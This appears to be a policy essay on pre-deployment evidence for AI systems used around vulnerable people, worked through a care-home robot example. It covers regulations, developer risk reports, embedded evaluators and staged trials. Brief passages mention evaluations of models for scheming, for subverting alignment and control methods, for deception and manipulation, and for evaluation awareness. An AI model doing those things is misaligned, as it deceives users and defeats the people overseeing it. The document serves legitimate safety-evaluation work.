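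From July 2027, operators in California will also have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts come from real users but are hard to interpret. A company that reports 1,000 referrals might have missed 100 people in crisis or 9,000. The number could rise because the chatbot has become better at recognizing distress, has more users or is making more of them distressed. To distinguish these explanations, the state would need an estimate of how many users were in crisis and information about what happened to those who were referred.

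Laws on the most capable AI models add little here. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not require them to test how their models affect ordinary users.

### What developers report about people

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Some include experiments with people, though these often measure misuse. For its 2025 card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites concerning results from such trials as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

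This is a good way to find out whether a model helps someone who wants to do harm. Finding out whether the model harms someone who trusts it would need a different trial with different participants.

For its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, some of whom rated the model's replies. Those raters could judge whether a reply was appropriate, but not what a distressed person would do after reading it.

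Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are closer to safety cases. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes claims about whether the company's models might pursue goals nobody intended and cause a catastrophe. For example, it rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed as "very unlikely". Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

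Even if all these claims are true, they don't show that a model is safe to use in a care home. A model could be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still tell one resident in fifty to take a second blood-pressure pill.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make structured, standardized claims that someone else could verify or falsify. This is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic's report does have a structure. But an outsider would struggle to say what observation would prove "very unlikely" wrong, whereas they could test a claim of one injury per 100,000 hours.

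### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems during development, and that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. For example, testing a finished robot would not show whether the company reads its injury reports.

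In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to what Anthropic's own employees have. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't block METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower:

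- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

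In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that such arrangements have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

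Von Arx's criticism is persuasive, because a conversation with an engineer can reveal a problem an evaluator would not have known to look for. But even full access would not give evaluators evidence about users that the company had never collected. Transluce's review is the most relevant to a care home, since a manipulative model could harm a lonely resident, but it examined OpenAI's tests rather than running a trial with people.

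### Low risk, weak evidence

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The outside reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

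The reason matters because capabilities change. If METR is right, Anthropic's evidence could become out of date with its next, more capable model.

The review was fairly light. It predated the new access arrangement, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was subject to a veto by Anthropic, which removed nothing. Even so, after seeing examples missing from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

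METR has raised similar concerns about Anthropic's evidence on automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's finding about its model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. That is fewer people than the 24 students, and the staff were judging their own employer's product.

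In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Giving outside evaluators more access has not always given the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust the company's.

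A manufacturer could meet many of these requirements without ever observing a resident with the robot:

| Rule or practice | Evidence required or examined | Tests with real users | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025), factory robots | Risk assessment, force, stopping time and distance | Not required | Optional |
| ISO 13482 (2014), personal care robots | Risk assessment, measurements and practical tests | No minimum number or length | Optional |
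| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Risk assessment and technical documents | Not required | For some listed types |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests against thresholds set in advance, then monitoring | Optional; six months, extendable to twelve, for listed uses | For some systems |
| Medical device rules | Evidence for the stated medical purpose | Often, with no standard length | Usually |
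| New York and California companion laws | Crisis procedures; referral counts in California from 2027 | Not required | No audit required |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Argument that catastrophic risk is low | Not the focus | METR reviewed some sections |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Models, internal tests and safeguards | Not the focus | Yes, within limits the company agrees to |

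## What evidence to require before deployment

Care homes, insurers and regulators can ask for more evidence than the law requires. They can borrow from medicine, safety engineering and software development, which each have an established way of deciding when something is ready for use. These methods work less well for a machine whose safety depends on how people respond to it.

### Drug trials, safety cases and canaries

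New drugs go through trials in phases, each larger than the last and started only if the results so far justify it. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, mainly to look for side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a much larger group. After approval, regulators continue to collect reports of harm.

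*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to medical AI. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers the stage between tests on stored data and large trials, when a system first affects the care of patients. Its 27 items, chosen with the help of 151 experts, focus on safety, usefulness at small scale, how the system and its users affect each other, and preparation for a larger trial. A comparison group is optional because studies this small can rarely show which treatment works better. Vasey and colleagues also warn that following a reporting guideline doesn't make a study good.

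The comparison with drugs fails partly because a pill stays the same from one phase to the next, while an AI system may change every week. DECIDE-AI lets researchers improve the system during the early stage, if they do so safely and report the changes, but expects them to keep the version unchanged during the large trial. That works only if the company can go that long without updating it. DECIDE-AI also concentrates on systems that advise a person, who can reject bad advice, whereas the assistant robot acts by itself, sometimes beside a resident who can't object.

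Medical AI devices are often cleared without the later phases of testing. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports its main finding in its title and calls for preregistered trials at a range of sites.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers divide a claim into smaller ones and support each separately. The claim about the robot's injury rate might depend on three smaller claims: the motors can't exceed a force limit, residents can stop the arm, and staff notice when something is wrong. Engineers can establish the force limit on a test bench, but the other two claims depend on people, whose behavior engineers can't specify as they would a motor's.

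*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes further problems on the AI side. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, testers often have no agreed right answer to check its output against, and a supplier can make updates that the owner doesn't control. The paper proposes that independent validators check safety cases and that a public registry keep the approved versions. A safety case would still help a care home by showing which of the smaller claims lack evidence. Someone would then have to collect that evidence.

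Software companies often use a canary release, in which they give a new version to a small share of users and watch what happens. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends increasing the share gradually, with automatic criteria for continuing and triggers for returning to the old version. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls for organizations to decide in advance which of an agent's decisions a person must approve, which a person can review later, and which need no review.

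A canary release tries an update at a few sites first, so that the company can return to the old version if something goes wrong. Its weak point is that restoring the software, which takes minutes, doesn't undo an injury such as a resident's broken hip. A canary release can also miss problems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that the failure rate of such a release depends on how representative the deployment is and how the monitoring works. If the first care homes to volunteer have twice the usual number of nurses, the update could work well there and badly elsewhere.

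### A sequence of five steps

Some medical researchers already combine these approaches. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes four phases. Before a system moves from one to the next, it requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to roll back. In the second phase, silent deployment, the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. For the assistant robot, the software could draft answers to residents' questions without speaking them, and nurses could check the drafts. This would show whether the software understands residents, but not what residents would do with its answers. As the paper says, success in this phase doesn't by itself justify live use.

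*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) warns that people often cite studies with very different designs as if they all supported the same claim. The sequence below therefore states a separate claim for each step.

| Step | Claim it can support | Evidence needed to proceed | Finding that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory laboratory study | These hazards exist, and one design handles them better than another | A fix for each serious hazard; contact forces within limits | A serious hazard with no fix |
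| Preregistered study with representative users and the autonomous system | These users can use the real product safely for one session | A result within a limit set in advance | A result outside that limit |
| Supervised field trial | The system works for months in ordinary places with a supervisor present | Few interventions, and no rise in near misses | A serious injury, or one that only the supervisor prevented |
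| Limited release with a stopping rule | Without a supervisor, this version injures people at no more than the stated rate in places like these | Enough hours of use with few enough injuries | Injuries that come sooner than the rule allows |
| Monitoring | Harm has not risen sharply since release | Continued reports, with hours of use | More injuries than a preset trigger, or a new kind of serious harm |

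The number of participants needed at a given step depends on the product. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), which adapts a framework for new surgical techniques to AI, bases the number on the risk, how common the outcome is and how precise the answer needs to be. It also points out that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use. Twenty-four students may be plenty for the exploratory step, which aims to find hazards, but would be far too few for the limited release.

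### A supervised trial in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the supervised step. The study tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred patients at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

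A doctor watched every conversation by video call and was instructed to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the chatbot seriously distressed the patient, if its replies could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they made remarks to three patients. One remark corrected the chatbot, which had referred to a past operation as if it were still to come.

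No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, by the zero-event calculation. The team switched to a faster model after 50 conversations, so the limit for either model alone is about 6%. The doctors corrected errors straight afterwards, so the study can't show what patients would have done without those corrections.

The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and they needed a computer to take part. The study excluded pregnant patients and patients with mental health complaints, but one of each still talked to the chatbot because the reason on file for the visit was not what the patient wanted to discuss. A company that plans to keep certain users away from its product should expect some of them to reach it anyway. The trial is good evidence that AMIE was ready for a larger supervised trial. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as a first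 demonstration of feasibility and safety, and say more research is needed.

### The assistant robot, step by step

The plan below is for the care-home claim of no more than one injury per 100,000 hours. It covers only physical injuries from the robot's movements. Advice about medicines needs its own claim, so the robot passes questions about medicines to a nurse until the team has evidence for one. All the results are invented.

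In the laboratory, the team swings the robot's arm into a padded dummy 3,000 times, and the force stays within the limit every time. The team also watches 24 students use the robot. Several reach for the cup early and put a hand under the arm, so the engineers slow down the end of the handover. The team now has a fix for every serious hazard it found, so it proceeds.

In a preregistered study, the team recruits 150 residents, half of them with serious cognitive impairment. Each resident or their legal representative consents, and a nurse stays close by. The robot runs on its own software, with no hidden operator. Each resident asks the robot to stop once, while its arm is moving toward a cushion.

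Residents, families and the team have agreed that a failure rate above 5% would be too high, so the team publishes in advance a criterion that the robot may ignore at most 2 of the 150 requests. With two failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4%, and with three it is just over 5%. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has an 81% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 5% has less than a 2% chance.

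The robot ignores 18 requests, so the step has failed. Fifteen of them came from residents with serious impairment, who often speak too quietly or use different words. Leaving those residents out of the analysis, as someone at the company suggests, would not change the result, because the other 75 had three failures, which is already too many. The claim would also no longer cover half of the people it was for.

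The engineers add a soft cover that stops the arm when anyone pushes it. The team repeats the study with 150 new residents, because the new design is a response to the first group's failures and might suit only them. This time one resident can't stop the arm. The upper limit is about 3%, and the team proceeds. (Even 3% would be far too high if the arm could crush someone, but the force limit makes that unlikely.)

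**Supervised field trial.** Ten care homes each run one robot for ten hours a day, with a supervisor who can stop it. The trial lasts 26 weeks, which is long enough for staff to stop paying attention. Because supervisors prevent injuries, the team counts every intervention, and two people from outside the company separately judge from video whether someone would have been hurt without it. Caban proposes that raters whose scores decide a deployment should reach agreement of at least 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

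The robot injures nobody in 18,200 hours, the raters find no intervention that prevented a serious injury, and near misses do not rise in the last two months. The result still rules out only injury rates above about one per 6,000 hours, which is more than 16 times the permitted rate. It justifies removing the supervisors from a few homes, but it doesn't support the claim.

**Limited release.** The robot now works without supervisors, in more homes as the hours add up.

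| Homes | Total hours at the end | Time in this stage | Stop the release after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 50 days | The first injury |
| 30 | 35,000 | 100 days | The second injury in total |
| 100 | 630,000 | 595 days | The third injury in total |

If the robot's true injury rate were exactly at the limit, it would have at most a 5% chance of triggering the rule in each of the first two stages, so an injury that early is a strong sign that the rate is higher. If the release reaches 630,000 hours with two or fewer injuries, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is at most one per 100,000 hours, which supports the claim.

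Starting with few homes limits the damage from slow reporting. Suppose the robot really injures someone every 1,000 hours, and the company takes a week to hear of the first injury and switch off the robots. In that week, robots in ten homes would run for another 700 hours and probably cause at most one more injury. Robots in a hundred homes would run for another 7,000 hours and cause about seven.

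A robot with a fifth of the permitted injury rate has about an 86% chance of getting through the whole release, but one with half the permitted rate has only a 39% chance. The manufacturer therefore needs a robot considerably safer than the claim requires. These figures optimistically assume that every hour is independent, so a careful team would plan for more hours or more homes.

### Reports that outsiders can check

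A care-home manager who reads about these studies needs to know how researchers ran them. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard form for researchers to attach to their papers. On it, they would report whether the robot was autonomous or had a hidden operator, why they chose their number of participants, whom they excluded before and after the study, and whether they preregistered their hypotheses. They would also list the participants' characteristics beside those of the intended users. If the form listed "students, average age 22" next to "care-home residents, average age 85", most buyers would see that the results may not apply to their residents.

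Better reports would also make it easier to combine studies. Bagchi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that could use only 26 of the 121 relevant studies it found. The reporting fields Bagchi and colleagues describe don't include injuries, near misses or the software version, so a team making a safety claim should add those.

HRI researchers are adopting such standards slowly. Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues turned the form into a web page and asked nine experienced researchers to try it (*Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*). Seven thought that making it mandatory would benefit the field, but two somewhat disagreed that it would benefit authors, who have to fill it in. The paper also cites a review of 18 conferences from 2022, which found that only two had guidelines on transparency and reproducibility. A working group of the engineering association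 IEEE is writing a fuller guide to studies with people. In May, Bagchi was still looking for people to check the draft and expected to submit it for publication this year (*Call for Reviewers*, 2026).

Gunes and colleagues support preregistration but worry that researchers will stick to a poor plan because they fear rejection if they change it. They suggest allowing additional analyses and changes that improve the study. For a safety study, a reasonable compromise is to set the passing criterion in advance and label everything else as exploratory. If the team finds a better measure halfway through, it can report the results of both the original and the new one.

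They also recommend sharing data, code and tools, and want reviewers to stop penalizing replications for lack of novelty. Robot manufacturers won't publish all their code, but an independent laboratory could check it in confidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ranks openness in four levels: researchers disclose what they did, share their materials, let an outsider verify them, and have others repeat the analysis or the study. It cites a project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same general conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. A claim that includes a rate depends on the estimate as well as the general conclusion, so someone outside the company should reanalyze the injury data before the care homes rely on it. A different team should also repeat the study of stopping the arm in another region where residents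 speak differently.

### What monitoring misses

After the limited release, the company sells 1,000 robots and collects reports of injuries. These reports cover far more use than any trial but are much harder to interpret.

Some injuries go unreported. If staff report only half of all injuries to the company, a reported rate of one per 100,000 hours means a true rate of two. Injuries can also go unreported during the limited release, so the team should compare staff reports with contact sensor data and hospital records.

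The company may also not know how much people use the robots. Suppose it receives three injury reports in a year. If all 1,000 robots run ten hours a day, the injury rate is one per 1.2 million hours. If only 50 do and the rest are unused, the rate is one per 61,000 hours, which is above the limit. The robots should therefore log their hours. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends also recording the software version, the system's actions and every time a person took over, in a form that protects users' privacy.

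Even complete reports don't show what would have happened without the robot. Residents also fall in homes that have no robot, and the falls a robot prevents by fetching things never appear in a report. One solution is a stepped-wedge design, in which homes receive the robot in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The company has to arrange this before it ships the robots, because afterwards no homes are waiting.

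Somebody must also decide when the reports are bad enough to act on. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) finds that existing medical frameworks don't specify which monitoring signals should lead to a formal re-evaluation. For the assistant robot, the company could set the trigger at seven injuries in 30 days. If all 1,000 robots were in use and the injury rate were at the limit, it would expect three injuries in that period. Seven or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A slow rise could stay below this trigger for months, so the company should also check the yearly total.

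### Objections to a demanding standard

The limited release takes about two years, and supervising the field trial costs about $730,000 at $40 an hour. The company can recover some of that money by charging the first 100 homes for their robots, but this doesn't shorten the delay. A large company could bear the expense and delay more easily than a university spin-off, so a strict standard might leave care homes with fewer products to choose from.

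Delay may also hurt people who would have benefited. Suppose 1,000 other homes wait two years for the robot, which would have run for 7.3 million hours there. If it prevents one broken hip per 50,000 hours by saving residents a trip across the room, 146 people break a hip because of the delay. A robot that injures people at the maximum permitted rate would have caused 73 injuries in that time, so waiting would have done more harm than good. But if the robot prevents no falls and injures someone every 1,000 hours, waiting avoids 7,300 injuries. Nobody knows which case applies before the trials. The possible harm from delay is therefore a good reason to measure benefits from the start and expand faster if they are large, but it doesn't justify skipping the trials.

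AI systems also change faster than anyone can test them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that its advice on recording versions doesn't solve this. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the force limit and the soft cover independent of the language model, so that much of the evidence about collisions still applies after an update. This doesn't help with harms that come from conversation. A six-month trial of whether residents become dependent on the robot would probably produce results about a model that the company had already replaced. The team could instead treat updates as part of what it is testing, but the result would hold only if later updates were no more drastic than those in the trial.

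Trials expose people to risk, including residents who can't consent for themselves and visitors who never agreed to take part. The sequence reduces this risk by starting with dummies and supervisors and by letting few people meet the robot until the evidence justifies more. Some risk remains, because learning how the robot behaves around frail people eventually requires putting it near them. Selling it untested would expose more of them, without a supervisor or a stopping rule.

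The limit is the hardest choice to defend. At one injury per 100,000 hours, fifty homes that each ran the robot for ten hours a day could expect nearly two injuries a year. A regulator might accept a rate that the injured residents would not. A robot with two injuries could also pass while one with three failed, even though chance alone could produce that difference. Setting the limit in advance, with residents and families involved, at least prevents the manufacturer from choosing one that its results already meet.

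### Stricter evidence for harm that can't be undone

Much of the cost comes from applying the same standard to every harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, argues that evidence should become stronger as the AI's output gets closer to an irreversible action by the surgeon. The same principle suits the assistant robot:

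| Possible harm | How serious and how reversible | Evidence before wide release |
|---|---|---|
| It brings the wrong book | Trivial, and anyone can correct it | Laboratory tests, then monitoring |
| A resident becomes dependent on its company | Can be serious, and slow to reverse | A field trial of at least six months with comparison homes |
| It gives wrong advice about a pill | Can be severe, but a nurse can catch it first | Silent deployment, then a nurse approves each answer |
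| It knocks someone over | Severe and often permanent | All the steps before wide release |

This answers much of the objection about cost and delay. The company could sell a version without an arm, which only talks and plays music, long before it finishes gathering evidence on collisions. It could also deliver benefits sooner by making a harm easier to reverse. If a nurse approves every answer about medicines, the software can start helping earlier, although the company then has to show that nurses keep reading the answers after the first few months.

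Scaling doesn't make rare, severe harms cheaper to measure. According to the same surgical review, studies of major bile duct injury, a rare complication, will need many hospitals and long follow-up, and better technical accuracy can't replace them. A small manufacturer whose robot could break someone's hip may therefore still be unable to afford the evidence. It might do better to use weaker motors, since it can prove on a test bench how hard they push.

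The team also has to guess how serious each harm is before seeing any. It might put small talk in the same row as the wrong book, then find after a year that one resident has stopped going to dinner so she can talk to the robot. It should then move small talk to a stricter row and run the trial it skipped.
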